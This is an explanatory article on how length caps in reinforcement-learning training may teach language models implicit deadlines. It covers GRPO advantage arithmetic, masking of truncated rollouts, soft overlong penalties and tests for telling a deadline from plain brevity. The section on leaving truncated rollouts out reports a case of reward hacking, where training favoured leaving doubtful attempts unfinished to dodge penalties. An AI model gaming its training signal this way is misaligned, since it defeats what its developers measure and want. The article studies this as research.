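# Implicit deadlines learned from length caps in reinforcement learning

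## How a length cap enters reinforcement learning

An implicit deadline is a model's tendency to finish before a particular point in a text or task because training enforced a limit there, even though nobody told the model about the limit. During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model generates its own attempts at a task, and its developers adjust it according to how those attempts score. Nearly every run caps the length of an attempt, mostly to save computing time and memory. The cap may also affect how the finished model behaves, and some argue that such an effect would reveal something about the model's goals.

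### From prompt to update

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token and appends it to the text, then the model computes the probabilities again. One of these tokens, the end-of-sequence token, marks the text as complete, and generation stops when the software draws it. The end-of-sequence token has some probability at every position, and training can raise or lower that probability as it can for any other token.

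A rollout is one complete attempt at a task that a model generates during training. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this process in standard reinforcement learning terms: each token is an action, and the episode runs from the first token until the end-of-sequence token or the maximum length. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training scores the model. In a board game or robot simulation, the environment usually ends the episode, because the player has won or lost or has used up its moves. A language model partly controls the length of its episodes because it ends most of them itself, by producing the end-of-sequence token.

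An ordinary program, called a checker, then scores the rollout. For a maths problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it comes only at the end, with nothing for good intermediate steps. This recipe spread quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the open attempts to reproduce R1.

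Trainers could discount such a reward so that a success at token 6,000 counted for less than one at token 600, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues find that nearly all training frameworks leave the discount switched off. With the discount off, a long correct answer gets the same reward as a short one, up to the cap, unless the developers add a separate term for length.

In the last step, the trainer updates the model. Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the trainer samples several rollouts from the same prompt, often eight, and averages their rewards. The update makes the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable, by an amount that depends on the distance from the average. If all the rollouts succeed or all fail, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the group, as Tang, Tao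 and colleagues (2026) note in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. A rollout that scored zero for reaching the length cap changes the model in the same way as one that scored zero for a wrong answer, because the update doesn't take into account the reason for the score.

### Why every run has a cap

The length cap is the fixed maximum number of tokens or steps a rollout may use. If a rollout reaches the cap before the model has finished, the software cuts the rollout off, which is called truncation.

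The main reason for a length cap is to limit computing time. A model generates tokens one after another, whereas the update can process all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel, so generation takes most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that with a cap of about 16,000 tokens, generating rollouts took 91% of the training time for a maths model and 84% for a code model. With caps of 32,000 or more, the share passed 95%. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports lower shares, from 64% to 82%, which also rise with the maximum length. A cap also limits memory use, since the hardware must store a representation of all the text so far while the model extends it.

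The third reason is stragglers. In the common synchronous set-up, the update cannot begin until the last rollout in the batch has ended, and lengths vary widely. *RollPacker* (2025) measured a 14-billion-parameter model under a 16,000-token cap. Three quarters of its responses ended within roughly 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000, and the processors that had finished early sat idle. In one workload in *TAILROLL* (2026), the median response had 77 tokens and the 99th percentile was 2,664. The longest request sets the duration of the step, even if work is moved between machines, so that request must either run faster or be stopped before it finishes. A cap is a blunt way to stop it, by setting a maximum length in advance.

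Published length caps differ by about a factor of ten. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of maths training, used a cap of 3,072 tokens "due to computational constraints". *EchoRL* (2026) allowed 8,192 tokens, and *RLPE* (2026) allowed 32,768, with 256 rollouts per training step. These are research set-ups, mostly on small models, and they do not show what caps the largest laboratories use for their flagship systems.

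How often a model hits its length cap matters at least as much as the cap's size, because a cap that rollouts almost never reach can teach the model very little. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) set a cap of about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of rollouts would exceed it at the start of training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a small reasoning model trained on logic puzzles with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Before training, 90% of its responses to the hard puzzles and 25% of its responses to the easy ones hit the limit. A cap that cuts off 90% of responses is one of the strongest influences on training.

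### When the cap counts turns

An agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as run commands, read their output and edit files. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's rollout as model outputs alternating with responses from the environment, with a single reward at the end. Each model output, such as a tool call, is one turn, so the cap may limit turns, tokens or both.

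Tang and colleagues trained a coding agent with both limits, allowing each training rollout at most 65,536 tokens and 60 turns. Exceeding either limit counted as truncation, but a submission on the sixtieth turn counted as complete. For testing, they allowed 131,072 tokens and 150 turns. They set lower limits for training, again to save money, because training needs several rollouts per task for every update, while testing needs only one attempt at a time. An agent can therefore learn to work within 60 turns and then be given 150.

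Agents must also usually submit their work, so a correct fix earns no reward if the turns run out before the agent submits it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), researchers tested the code left by truncated rollouts and found that about 24.3% of the rollouts had fixed the problem but received zero reward. The average reward declined during training, and the training eventually collapsed. The researchers then changed the rule so that the system submitted whatever was in the files when the budget ran out.

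### One problem under an 8,000-token cap

Suppose a developer trains a model on competition maths with a cap of 8,000 tokens and eight rollouts per problem. On one problem, three rollouts reach the correct answer within the cap, the longest at 6,000 tokens. Three others finish with a wrong answer. The last two are unfinished at token 8,000, and the software cuts them off. One has been repeating the same steps, while the other is a careful derivation that would have reached the correct answer at token 9,000.

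The checker looks for a final answer in each rollout. It gives a reward of 1 to the three correct rollouts and 0 to the other five. The careful derivation gets 0 because it contains no final answer. The group's average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The correct answer at 6,000 tokens scores 0.625 above the average, so the update makes it more probable. The derivation scores 0.375 below the average, the same as the wrong answers, so the update makes its 8,000 tokens of sound reasoning a little less probable.

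Some developers want this effect. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) states the same rule as a formula, a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and no longer than a threshold and 0 otherwise, and uses it on purpose to make answers shorter. *DLER* (2025) calls truncation the simplest length penalty, which stretches the term, since an ordinary length penalty takes away more reward the longer the output grows, and here the reward is flat up to a cliff. Where a developer sets the cap only to save money, the arithmetic is the same. (It changes if the developer leaves truncated rollouts out of the update, as some do.)

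The 8,000-token cap is a setting in the training software and does not appear in the prompt. Yang, Liu and colleagues print their prompts in full. These contain instructions to reason clearly step by step and to put the final answer in a box on the last line, but nothing about length. If the model adapts to the cap, it does so only through the training updates, which make some texts more probable and others less.

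Other set-ups state the limit in the prompt. In *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a model collects passages of evidence from a long document, and the prompt states how many times it may add, drop or link them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compares two system prompts that differ only in whether they allow no reasoning or 1,024 tokens of it. A model that keeps to a limit it has just read is following an instruction, which is not evidence that it has learned an implicit deadline. The coding set-up of Tang and colleagues falls in between. Some of its automatic messages remind the agent to reserve steps for checking and submission, so an agent trained with them gets a hint that its steps are limited.

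Yang, Liu and colleagues noticed the side effect in their own runs, writing that the limit may introduce "an implicit selection pressure against excessively long generations". At the start, about a tenth of the responses hit the 3,072-token cap. The share then fell rapidly and stayed low, and they suggest that the model gradually adapted to the available length. Several kinds of adaptation would produce the same curve. The model would stop hitting the cap if it had learned to say everything in fewer words, but also if it wrote as expansively as before and hurried only as it neared token 3,000.

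### Four claims

The argument that leads from a cap to a conclusion about a model's goals consists of four claims.

1. Caps reward early finishing: other things being equal, training under a cap favours rollouts that end before it.
2. Models learn this as a deadline, tied to a particular position or step count, and not merely as a general tendency to write less.
3. The habit outlasts the cap, so that a model with more room than it had in training still finishes as if the old limit applied.
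4. The habit tells us something about the time span of the model's goals, and in particular whether they end with the episode.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. The pressure in claim 1 is consistent with brevity, since a model that shortens every paragraph can stay under the cap without responding to where the cap is. It is also consistent with longer answers. In one run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens during training, while the share of rollouts without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. The average length of a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to whether it has learned a deadline.

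A true deadline might fade after a little further training under a larger cap, or disappear as soon as a prompt states that there is more room. This matters in practice because models are often tested with more room than they had in training, and a model that keeps to the old limit would leave some of it unused. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained with 3,072 tokens and tested with 8,192, and the coding agent's limit rose from 60 turns in training to 150 in testing.

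The step from claim 3 to claim 4 is a different kind of step, because it moves from what a model does to what it is trying to achieve. A model might wrap up near token 8,000 for as long as it is used simply because the updates made closing phrases more likely there. It could do this whether it cares about nothing after its answer ends, has aims that extend years ahead, or has no aims in any useful sense.

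## Why a cap rewards finishing early

A rollout that hits the cap before giving an answer scores zero. Training can therefore raise a model's average score by making its answers more accurate or by making it hit the cap less often. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a formula and tests it during the training of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models from Skywork AI.

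### Two ways to raise the score

Take one problem and a cap of T tokens, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Only finished rollouts can add to the average, so the average is a product:

expected reward = (probability of finishing within T tokens) × (accuracy among finished rollouts)

The training objective is the average of this product over all training problems, and increasing either factor raises it.

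Suppose 60% of rollouts finish and half of those are correct, for an expected reward of 0.30. The model then learns to finish sooner, so 90% of rollouts finish, but rushing lowers accuracy among them to 45%. The expected reward still rises to 0.405. Finishing sooner increases the expected reward as long as the higher finishing rate more than makes up for the lost accuracy, and here the finishing rate rose by half while accuracy fell by a tenth.

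The probability of finishing is often the easier factor to change. The model ends its own text, so training only has to make it stop sooner, whereas to become more accurate it has to solve problems that it used to get wrong. Reasoning models also tend to use more tokens than they need. The Skywork model, for example, came to use less than half as many tokens on a competition exam, at about the same accuracy. Once nearly every rollout finishes, though, the probability of finishing is close to 1 and only accuracy can still improve.

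The product doesn't depend on where under the cap a rollout ends. But a model's rollouts vary in length, so if they averaged 7,500 tokens under a cap of 8,000, many would hit the cap. To finish reliably, the model must either keep its typical length well below the cap or wrap up when it gets close.

Other pressures can outweigh the pressure to finish early. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), an agent searched for images over several steps and earned reward only for a correct result. Training made its rollouts longer, and more of them exhausted the budget. Presumably the agent gained more correct results by searching longer than it lost by running out of budget.

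### A group of eight

After subtracting the group's average reward from a rollout's reward, GRPO divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The result is the rollout's advantage, and its sign and size determine how the update changes the probability of that rollout's tokens.

Suppose that of eight rollouts on one problem, three are correct, two are wrong and three are cut off at the cap. If truncated rollouts score 0, as wrong ones do, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about +1.29. The wrong and truncated rollouts each get about −0.77.

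Some developers instead mask truncated rollouts, in one of two ways. Under full exclusion, the trainer leaves them out of both the average and the model update. Under update-only masking, their zeros still count towards the average, but the trainer leaves their tokens out of the update.

| Treatment of truncated rollouts | Correct (3) | Wrong (2) | Truncated (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
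| Full exclusion | +0.82 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Update-only masking | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |

With full exclusion, the average of the five finished rollouts is 0.6, so a correct answer gets a smaller positive advantage and a wrong one gets a larger negative advantage. Finishing with a wrong answer is now worse than not finishing. Update-only masking keeps some of the push to finish, even though it doesn't push down any truncated rollout. The three zeros still lower the average used to compute the advantages, so the finished rollouts' advantages add up to +2.32 and the update, on balance, makes finished text more probable.

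The same pattern holds on average over many groups. If p is the probability that a rollout finishes and a is the accuracy among finished rollouts, then scoring truncated rollouts as zero makes the expected reward pa. Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient ∇(pa), the direction that increases this reward. By the product rule, the gradient is a∇p + p∇a, where the first term pushes the model to finish and the second pushes it to be accurate.

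Masking subtracts b∇p from this, where b is the average that the trainer compares each rollout with. Under full exclusion, b equals a and only p∇a remains, so the direct push to finish is gone. Under update-only masking, b equals pa, which leaves (1 − p)a∇p + p∇a. If 40% of rollouts hit the cap, 40% of the push to finish survives. If 5% do, 5% survives. (This leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which rescales each group's update.)

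Two rollouts with equal advantages can still affect the model differently, because versions of GRPO spread an advantage over a rollout's tokens in different ways. The original version averages over the length of each rollout, so each token of an 8,000-token truncated derivation gets a quarter of the weight that a token of a 2,000-token wrong answer gets. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, weights every token equally, as do He and colleagues. Truncated rollouts are the longest in their group, so under equal weighting each of them affects the model more than a shorter wrong answer does.

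A cap can also be so tight that every rollout in a group hits it, in which case they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, call this reward starvation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A cap of 256 tokens cut off every rollout and the reward stayed flat. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, truncation fell to about 3% and the reward came close to its maximum.

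If 90% of rollouts hit the cap independently of one another, about 43% of groups of eight contain no finished rollout. If 40% do, fewer than one group in a thousand contains none. Real truncations cluster on hard problems, so the true shares of such groups are higher. A model therefore learns the most from a cap when truncation is common but most groups still contain some finished answers.

### Skywork's first training stage

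He et al. trained their 7-billion-parameter maths model in stages, raising the length cap from one stage to the next. The Stage I cap was 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of responses hit it at the start of training.

Training accuracy, which counts truncated responses as failures, rose from the start. Over the first 100 steps, the gain came mainly from a steep drop in truncation, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. After about step 100, accuracy among finished responses began to rise slowly too. Training accuracy is the product of the share of responses that finish and the accuracy among those responses, so the model could raise it at first by finishing more often, even as its accuracy on finished responses fell.

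The fall in accuracy among finished responses has two possible causes, which the training curves do not separate. The model may have cut its reasoning short and made more mistakes, or it may have reasoned as well as before while the mix of finished responses changed. Hard problems need more tokens, so at the start of training, attempts at them were more likely to be cut off and left out of the average. Once those attempts began to finish, they would have lowered the average even if the model had become no worse at any single problem.

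A fixed set of test problems removes this ambiguity. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, starting with an 8,000-token stage. The average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000 in the first 600 steps, which the study attributes to the cap. In this run, the shortening came with a real but modest loss of accuracy. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 44.6% by step 1,200, before partly recovering to 46.8% by step 2,300.

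Shorter answers under a cap are weaker evidence that the cap caused the change when a study measures nothing else. *CodeReasoner* (2025) trained a model to reason about programs and found that its answers were truncated less often and became shorter on average. It gives the cap as one reason and the task as another, since GRPO has also shortened responses in other work on code but often lengthens them in maths.

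### Leaving truncated rollouts out

He and colleagues tested whether they could improve accuracy within the cap without also teaching the model to shorten its answers. They ran Stage I in three versions: with truncated responses scored as failures, with full exclusion, and with update-only masking. All three used the same starting model, an 8,000-token cap and groups of sixteen.

Full exclusion raised accuracy among finished responses, but the share of truncated responses also climbed steadily, and overall training accuracy fell. He and colleagues describe this as "a form of reward hacking", which means scoring well on the measure used in training while missing what the developers wanted. In the group of eight, a doubtful attempt gets an advantage of −1.22 if it ends in a wrong answer and 0 if it runs past the cap, so the model could do better by leaving its doubtful attempts unfinished.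 Another possible explanation is that longer reasoning is simply more accurate, and full exclusion removes the penalty for running over. He and colleagues do not report which attempts ran over, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

Update-only masking gave results between the other two, as expected from the (1 − p) share of the push that remains. Overall training accuracy kept rising, and accuracy among finished responses dropped early, as it had without a mask. When the researchers tested the models with a 32,000-token limit, all three versions were equally accurate, so they trained their released models without a mask.

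Other developers do mask truncated rollouts, mainly because they argue that scoring them zero adds noise. A truncated rollout gets a zero because it produced no answer, which is weak evidence that its reasoning was bad. *DAPO* warns that such zeros may confuse the model about which reasoning is valid. When its developers added masking, which they call "overlong filtering", to plain GRPO, training became more stable and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% to 36%.

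The amount of noise depends on what the cap cuts off. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) compared runs with and without masking under several caps, and found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but much less at 20,000. At 20,000 tokens, the truncated text was often repetition that would never have ended, and penalising that does no harm, whereas more of the text cut off at 8,000 was reasoning that needed more tokens to finish.

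*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found the same trend across its four stages. Masking helped at a cap of 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of outputs initially ran over the cap, and helped less at 16,000. It made almost no difference at 24,000, and at 32,000 the model did better without it. According to the paper, the result at 8,000 contradicts the Skywork finding. The two teams started from different models and used different training data, and neither tested which difference mattered.

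*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* also suggests that masking helps a model learn when to stop. Endless repetition made up a growing share of the overlong rollouts without a mask, whereas its share fell and stayed low with one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the share is of overlong rollouts, not all rollouts. If penalising truncation first shortens the long-winded but sound derivations, repetition will make up more of the overlong rollouts that remain, even if it has become less common overall.

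One argument against masking is that nobody discards overlong answers once the model is in use. Kalomaze's blog post *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* says that masking "is the absence of pressure", since the model has no reason to avoid a situation that training ignores. Masking also discards answers to hard problems more often than answers to easy ones, because hard problems tend to need longer reasoning.

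The post's main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce DeepSeek's R1. Its developers called overlong filtering essential to stability, but they later saw rewards rise while test results got worse. kalomaze concedes that too many other things varied to prove the mask was at fault.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*. They trained coding models while masking different proportions of the truncated responses. Masking more of them made responses grow faster and settle closer to the cap. Responses grew about as fast with just 30% masked as with all of them masked. Full masking also made performance rise quickly and then drop.

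One compromise checks a truncated response for repetition by comparing its last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. If they differ, the response is masked with a set probability, which spares it the penalty. Endless repetition is therefore always penalized, but unfinished reasoning only some of the time. Training was more stable with this version than with full masking or none, and final performance was higher.

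Masking truncated attempts reportedly made training more stable for DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent, but the run that collapsed in *SWE-Master* also masked them. SWE-Master's developers suspect that the two agents' starting points explain the difference, since DeepSWE had no preliminary training on worked examples and used simpler tasks. Their replacement stopped masking and also submitted unfinished work for scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking.

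Whether masking produces better models thus depends on the cap, the starting model and the data. It more clearly reduces the pressure to finish. Masking slowed the shortening of responses in the Skywork runs and made responses grow faster in those of Li and colleagues. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* is a partial exception, linking masking with shorter responses at 8,000 tokens, possibly because masking can still favour short answers indirectly when only answers that fit under the cap are reinforced. A search for implicit deadlines therefore has to take masking into account. If truncated responses are fully excluded, the cap exerts no direct pressure to finish, so not finding a deadline in such a model would be little evidence about caps in general.

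### A penalty that starts before the cap

*DAPO* also offers an alternative to the sudden loss of reward at the cap, which it calls soft overlong punishment. The idea is to start deducting reward some way before the cap and to deduct more with every further token. The developers set an expected maximum of 16,384 tokens and added a zone of 4,096 tokens beyond it, so generation stops at 20,480. For a response of L tokens, the length term is:

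- 0, if L ≤ 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if 16,384 < L ≤ 20,480
- −1, if L > 20,480

The trainer adds this length term to a correctness reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. (Without it, scoring failures −1 instead of 0 would change nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.) The totals are as follows.

| Where the response ends | Correct | Wrong |
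|---|---|---|
| Token 16,384 or earlier | +1 | −1 |
| Token 18,432, halfway through the zone | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Token 20,480 | 0 | −2 |

A response cut off at the cap has no answer, so it counts as wrong and scores −2. Within the zone, each extra token lowers the score by 1/4,096 of a point, so another thousand tokens lower it by about 0.24. A correct answer at the end of the zone still scores higher than a short wrong one.

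Adding the penalty to a recipe that already included overlong filtering raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38% to 41%. The combination is odd because filtering removes pressure from truncated rollouts and the penalty applies it. According to documentation quoted by kalomaze for verl, the training software that DAPO used, most of the experiments and the best one ran without filtering because the methods overlap. kalomaze objects that they work by different mechanisms, and the formulas support this. Filtering gives an overlong response no weight in the update, while the penalty makes a long correct answer worth less than a short correct one.

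### Which rewards could teach a deadline

A deadline is tied to a position, so a reward can teach one only if the best action depends on how far along the model is. For example, a model partway through a derivation might have a provisional answer with a 30% chance of being right. Completing the derivation would raise that chance to 80%.

Under a hard cap, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, stopping now with the provisional answer earns 0.3 on average. Continuing earns 0.8 times the chance of finishing before the cap, so it is better when that chance is above 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. If the cap is 8,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens of work remain, the model will almost certainly finish from token 2,000 and almost certainly fail from token 7,900. The best policy therefore changes from continuing to work to giving the provisional answer as the model nears the cap.

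If the cap is replaced with a fixed penalty per token, continuing for n tokens raises the expected reward when the gain in accuracy, 0.5 here, is greater than n times the penalty. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the thousand tokens reduce the reward by only 0.1, so they are worth writing. The calculation is the same at token 2,000 and at token 7,900, so this reward favours a habit of brevity but gives the model no reason to learn any particular position.

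The image-search agent's developers penalized length by subtracting either 0.02 or 0.05 times the rollout's length from the reward. The larger the penalty, the shorter the rollouts became. The smaller penalty left accuracy about the same on one test set, while the larger one reduced it.

More elaborate length penalties usually don't single out a fixed position either. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several. ALP multiplies the per-token penalty by the model's current accuracy on the problem, so it penalizes extra tokens more on easy problems than on hard ones. RLOO-LP compares a correct answer's length with the lengths of other correct answers to the same problem, so the average it uses falls as the model's answers get shorter. DRPO uses the cap in its formula, but only as a unit of length, so the weight of a correct answer declines smoothly as the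 answer gets longer. However, all these runs also had an ordinary cap of about 16,000 tokens, so the model could still learn a fixed position from the minority of rollouts that reached it.

DAPO's length penalty starts after token 16,384 and grows with each further token. This may be easier to learn from than a hard cap. If a hard cap cuts off both a rollout that would have needed 8,100 tokens and one that would have needed 20,000, both score zero, so a near miss earns no credit. Under DAPO's penalty, a correct answer that ends at token 17,000 scores about 0.24 more than one that ends at token 18,000, so training can reward small steps towards finishing sooner. A model trained this way might begin to wrap up near token 16,384, well before the point where generation is cut off.

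A hard cap or a penalty zone therefore gives a model an incentive to learn a deadline, while a fixed penalty per token does not on its own. The model may still never learn one. It would need some internal measure of how much it has written, and training examples that separate hurrying near the cap from being brief throughout. GRPO provides few such examples. When a rollout hits the cap at token 8,000, all its tokens receive the same negative advantage, including the opening restatement of the problem, so the update doesn't identify when the model should have wrapped up. That information could emerge only across many rollouts, because those that finished around token 7,500 would score better than those that continued.

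A model that becomes briefer throughout also gets fewer examples from which to learn a deadline, because fewer of its rollouts come near the cap. The cap then has less and less influence on training. Yang, Ma and colleagues report a run that may have gone this way. They put three maths problems into one prompt under a shared cap of 8,000 tokens, and the model kept credit for each correct answer it completed before the cut. Extra reasoning on one problem therefore reduced the reward only if it left too few tokens for another answer. During training the average length fell from 6,867 tokens to 5,034, while the accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509. The final average is almost 3,000 tokens below the cap, which suggests that the model became briefer throughout more than it rushed at the end, though an average cannot rule out rushing.

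Whether a model learns a length cap as a deadline probably depends largely on how often its rollouts hit the cap. *Budget Internalization* (2026) compared training sets of different difficulty and concluded that frequent truncation on hard problems led a model to treat the training budget as a strict limit, while a model trained on easier problems could still reason past it.

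## Telling a learned deadline from a habit of brevity

A model that has learned to treat the training length cap as a strict limit can hit it just as rarely as a model that has simply become terse. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at where in the text each model stops and what changes that stopping point.

### Three reasons an answer can be short

A brevity habit is a tendency to write less regardless of position or limit. A model with this habit skips a second check or a restatement of the problem as readily at token 500 as at token 7,500.

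An implicit deadline, by contrast, is tied to the position where training enforced a limit. A model with a deadline at 8,000 tokens writes as fully as ever on a problem that needs 3,000, and cuts its work short only on problems that would otherwise take it past the limit.

A budget belief is a model's estimate of how much room it has left, which can change with new information. "Belief" here means only an internal estimate that affects what the model writes. Until it gets new information, a model with a budget belief can behave exactly like one with an implicit deadline. An example would be coding agents that wrap up early because they misjudge their remaining room, which some developers call context anxiety.

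All three differ from obeying a limit stated in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to obey such limits by giving a length in each prompt and using a reward that combined correctness with keeping to that length. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, note that such training needs many different lengths, because the model has to learn to use the number it reads. An ordinary cap is the same for every prompt and isn't stated in any of them.

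A request to hurry also counts as a stated demand. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted three open reasoning models partway through a problem with instructions such as "Please answer faster". The models generally wrote less, but on harder tasks they sometimes stopped reasoning and immediately gave a wrong answer. This "panic" accounted for over 90% of the new errors. Tests for implicit deadlines therefore have to use prompts with no hint of urgency.

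The test also has to count the whole output. When the researchers forced the reasoning section to close early, the models often continued reasoning inside the final answer, which became as much as ten times longer than usual. Measuring only the reasoning section would have wrongly shown that these models had stopped reasoning.

### The stopping rate

The stopping rate at a given position is the probability that a model stops there if it has not stopped earlier. If the output is split into blocks of 1,000 tokens, the estimated stopping rate for the seventh block is the number of rollouts that end in that block divided by the number that reach it. Statisticians call this quantity a hazard and use it for death rates. The risk of dying at 90 among people who reach 90 is much higher than the share of all people who die at that age.

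Suppose a cap of 8,000 tokens is divided into eight blocks of 1,000. Policy A stops with probability 0.3 in every block. Policy B stops with probability 0.1 in each of the first six blocks and 0.7 in each of the last two. A rollout hits the cap if it gets through all eight blocks without stopping, which has a probability of 5.8% under A (0.7⁸) and 4.8% under B (0.9⁶ × 0.3²).

| | Policy A | Policy B |
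|---|---|---|
| Still writing at token 6,000 | 12% | 53% |
| Finish between tokens 6,000 and 8,000 | 6% | 48% |
| Hit the cap | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Average length, counted in whole blocks | 3,100 tokens | 5,400 tokens |

Both policies finish about 95% of the time, but only B has a deadline, because its chance of stopping rises sevenfold after token 6,000. A curve showing truncation falling during training, like the one Yang, Liu and colleagues published, is not enough to distinguish the two policies.

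Average length is no better a guide, since the policy with the deadline writes more. A model with a constant stopping rate and B's average length would stop with probability 0.12 per block and hit the cap 37% of the time. If longer reasoning is more accurate, a deadline therefore earns more reward under a cap, because the model can use most of the allowed length and still finish.

A stopping rate of 0.3 means that about 30% of the rollouts that reach a block come to a stopping point inside it. Within a single rollout, the probability of stopping is concentrated at particular positions. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) measured the probability of the token that closes the reasoning section in models with some weights removed to save computing. That token was typically the top choice at the position where the original model had stopped, but at positions more than 50 tokens earlier its typical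 probability was below one in ten billion.

If deadlines work in the same way, they would first make the model skip a check or settle for a provisional answer, which would then lead it to stop. The wording should therefore begin to change somewhat before the stopping rate rises.

### Moving the stopping point

Suppose the developers raise the limit to 16,000 tokens at test time without telling the model. The cap never appeared in the text, so raising it cannot affect either policy before token 8,000. Policy A still stops at a rate of 0.3 per block, policy B still stops at a higher rate after token 6,000, and about 95% of rollouts still finish by token 8,000. The only change is that the remaining rollouts, which training would have cut off, now continue. If the rates stay at 0.3 and 0.7, about 3% of A's rollouts and under 1% of B's are still running at token 10,000, but training gave no feedback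 past token 8,000, so the rates there could be anything. Raising the cap therefore shows whether the learned behavior persists, but telling a deadline from a habit of brevity still requires looking at how the stopping rate changes with length.

Inserting irrelevant text separates the policies more sharply. Researchers could put 4,000 tokens of filler at the start of the model's output, as if the model had written them, and then let it solve the problem. With no cap in force, policy A writes about 3,300 tokens of its own, with or without the filler. With the filler, policy B starts at token 4,000, so it has only two slow blocks before its rate jumps to 0.7, and it writes about 3,100 tokens of its own instead of 5,400. If the 8,000-token cap still applied and counted the filler, B would finish 93% of the time and A 76%.

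The position of the filler matters because a cap usually counts only the output. If the filler is in the prompt, a model that tracks the length of its own answer should be unaffected by it, whereas a model that tracks its position in the whole text would hurry 4,000 tokens too soon. Filler could also confuse a model, and testing several amounts guards against mistaking that confusion for a deadline. If the model has learned a deadline, 1,000 tokens of filler should bring the rise forward by 1,000 tokens, and 3,000 tokens should bring it forward by 3,000.

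Finally, researchers could tell the model that it has 16,000 tokens. Policy A ignores any limit, so its rate should stay at 0.3. Policy B's jump would stay at token 6,000 if it comes from an implicit deadline, but would move if it comes from a belief about the budget, perhaps to token 14,000 if the model keeps the same margin.

In this test, a model may treat the mention of extra room as a request for a longer answer, in which case even policy A would write more throughout. The test should therefore measure the position of the rise, not the total length. A jump that stays put is weaker evidence than one that moves, because the model may have a budget belief but no training in relating a number in the prompt to the length of its own output.

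### Hard problems shape the curve too

Stopping rates depend on the problems as well as on the model. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy problems, on which a model stops with probability 0.5 per block, and hard ones, on which it stops with probability 0.1. The combined rate falls from 0.30 in the first block to 0.11 in the eighth, even though the rate on each problem stays constant, because nearly all the remaining rollouts are on hard problems by then. This decline could hide the effect of a modest deadline. Conversely, if many problems in a test need about 6,500 tokens, the stopping rate will rise around that length even in a model that never trained under a cap.

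Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, offer a way to account for both difficulty and unfinished answers. They treat correct and incorrect finishes as competing risks, a method from medical statistics for patients who could die of more than one cause, and give each kind of finish its own stopping rate. A response that reaches the limit counts as censored, which means its eventual length and outcome are unknown. It was still unfinished at the limit, so it stays in the denominator for every block it reached. Dropping such responses would overstate the stopping rate, especially in the later blocks.

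One of their examples shows the three outcomes on a single problem, finding the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. In another, it reached a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still testing primes when it hit the 4,096-token limit.

The researchers collected ten responses from each of ten model configurations on 2,787 competition maths problems, then fitted a statistical model to 1,400 problems and kept the other 1,387 for testing. In every configuration, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then declined. The rate of incorrect finishes varied more, and in two Qwen3 configurations it stayed high at longer lengths. A change of one standard deviation in the main feature derived from difficulty labels roughly halved the rate of correct finishes and left the rate of incorrect ones almost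 unchanged. On the test problems, including information about the question reduced prediction error by 6.4%, while including the dependence on length reduced it by 3.0%.

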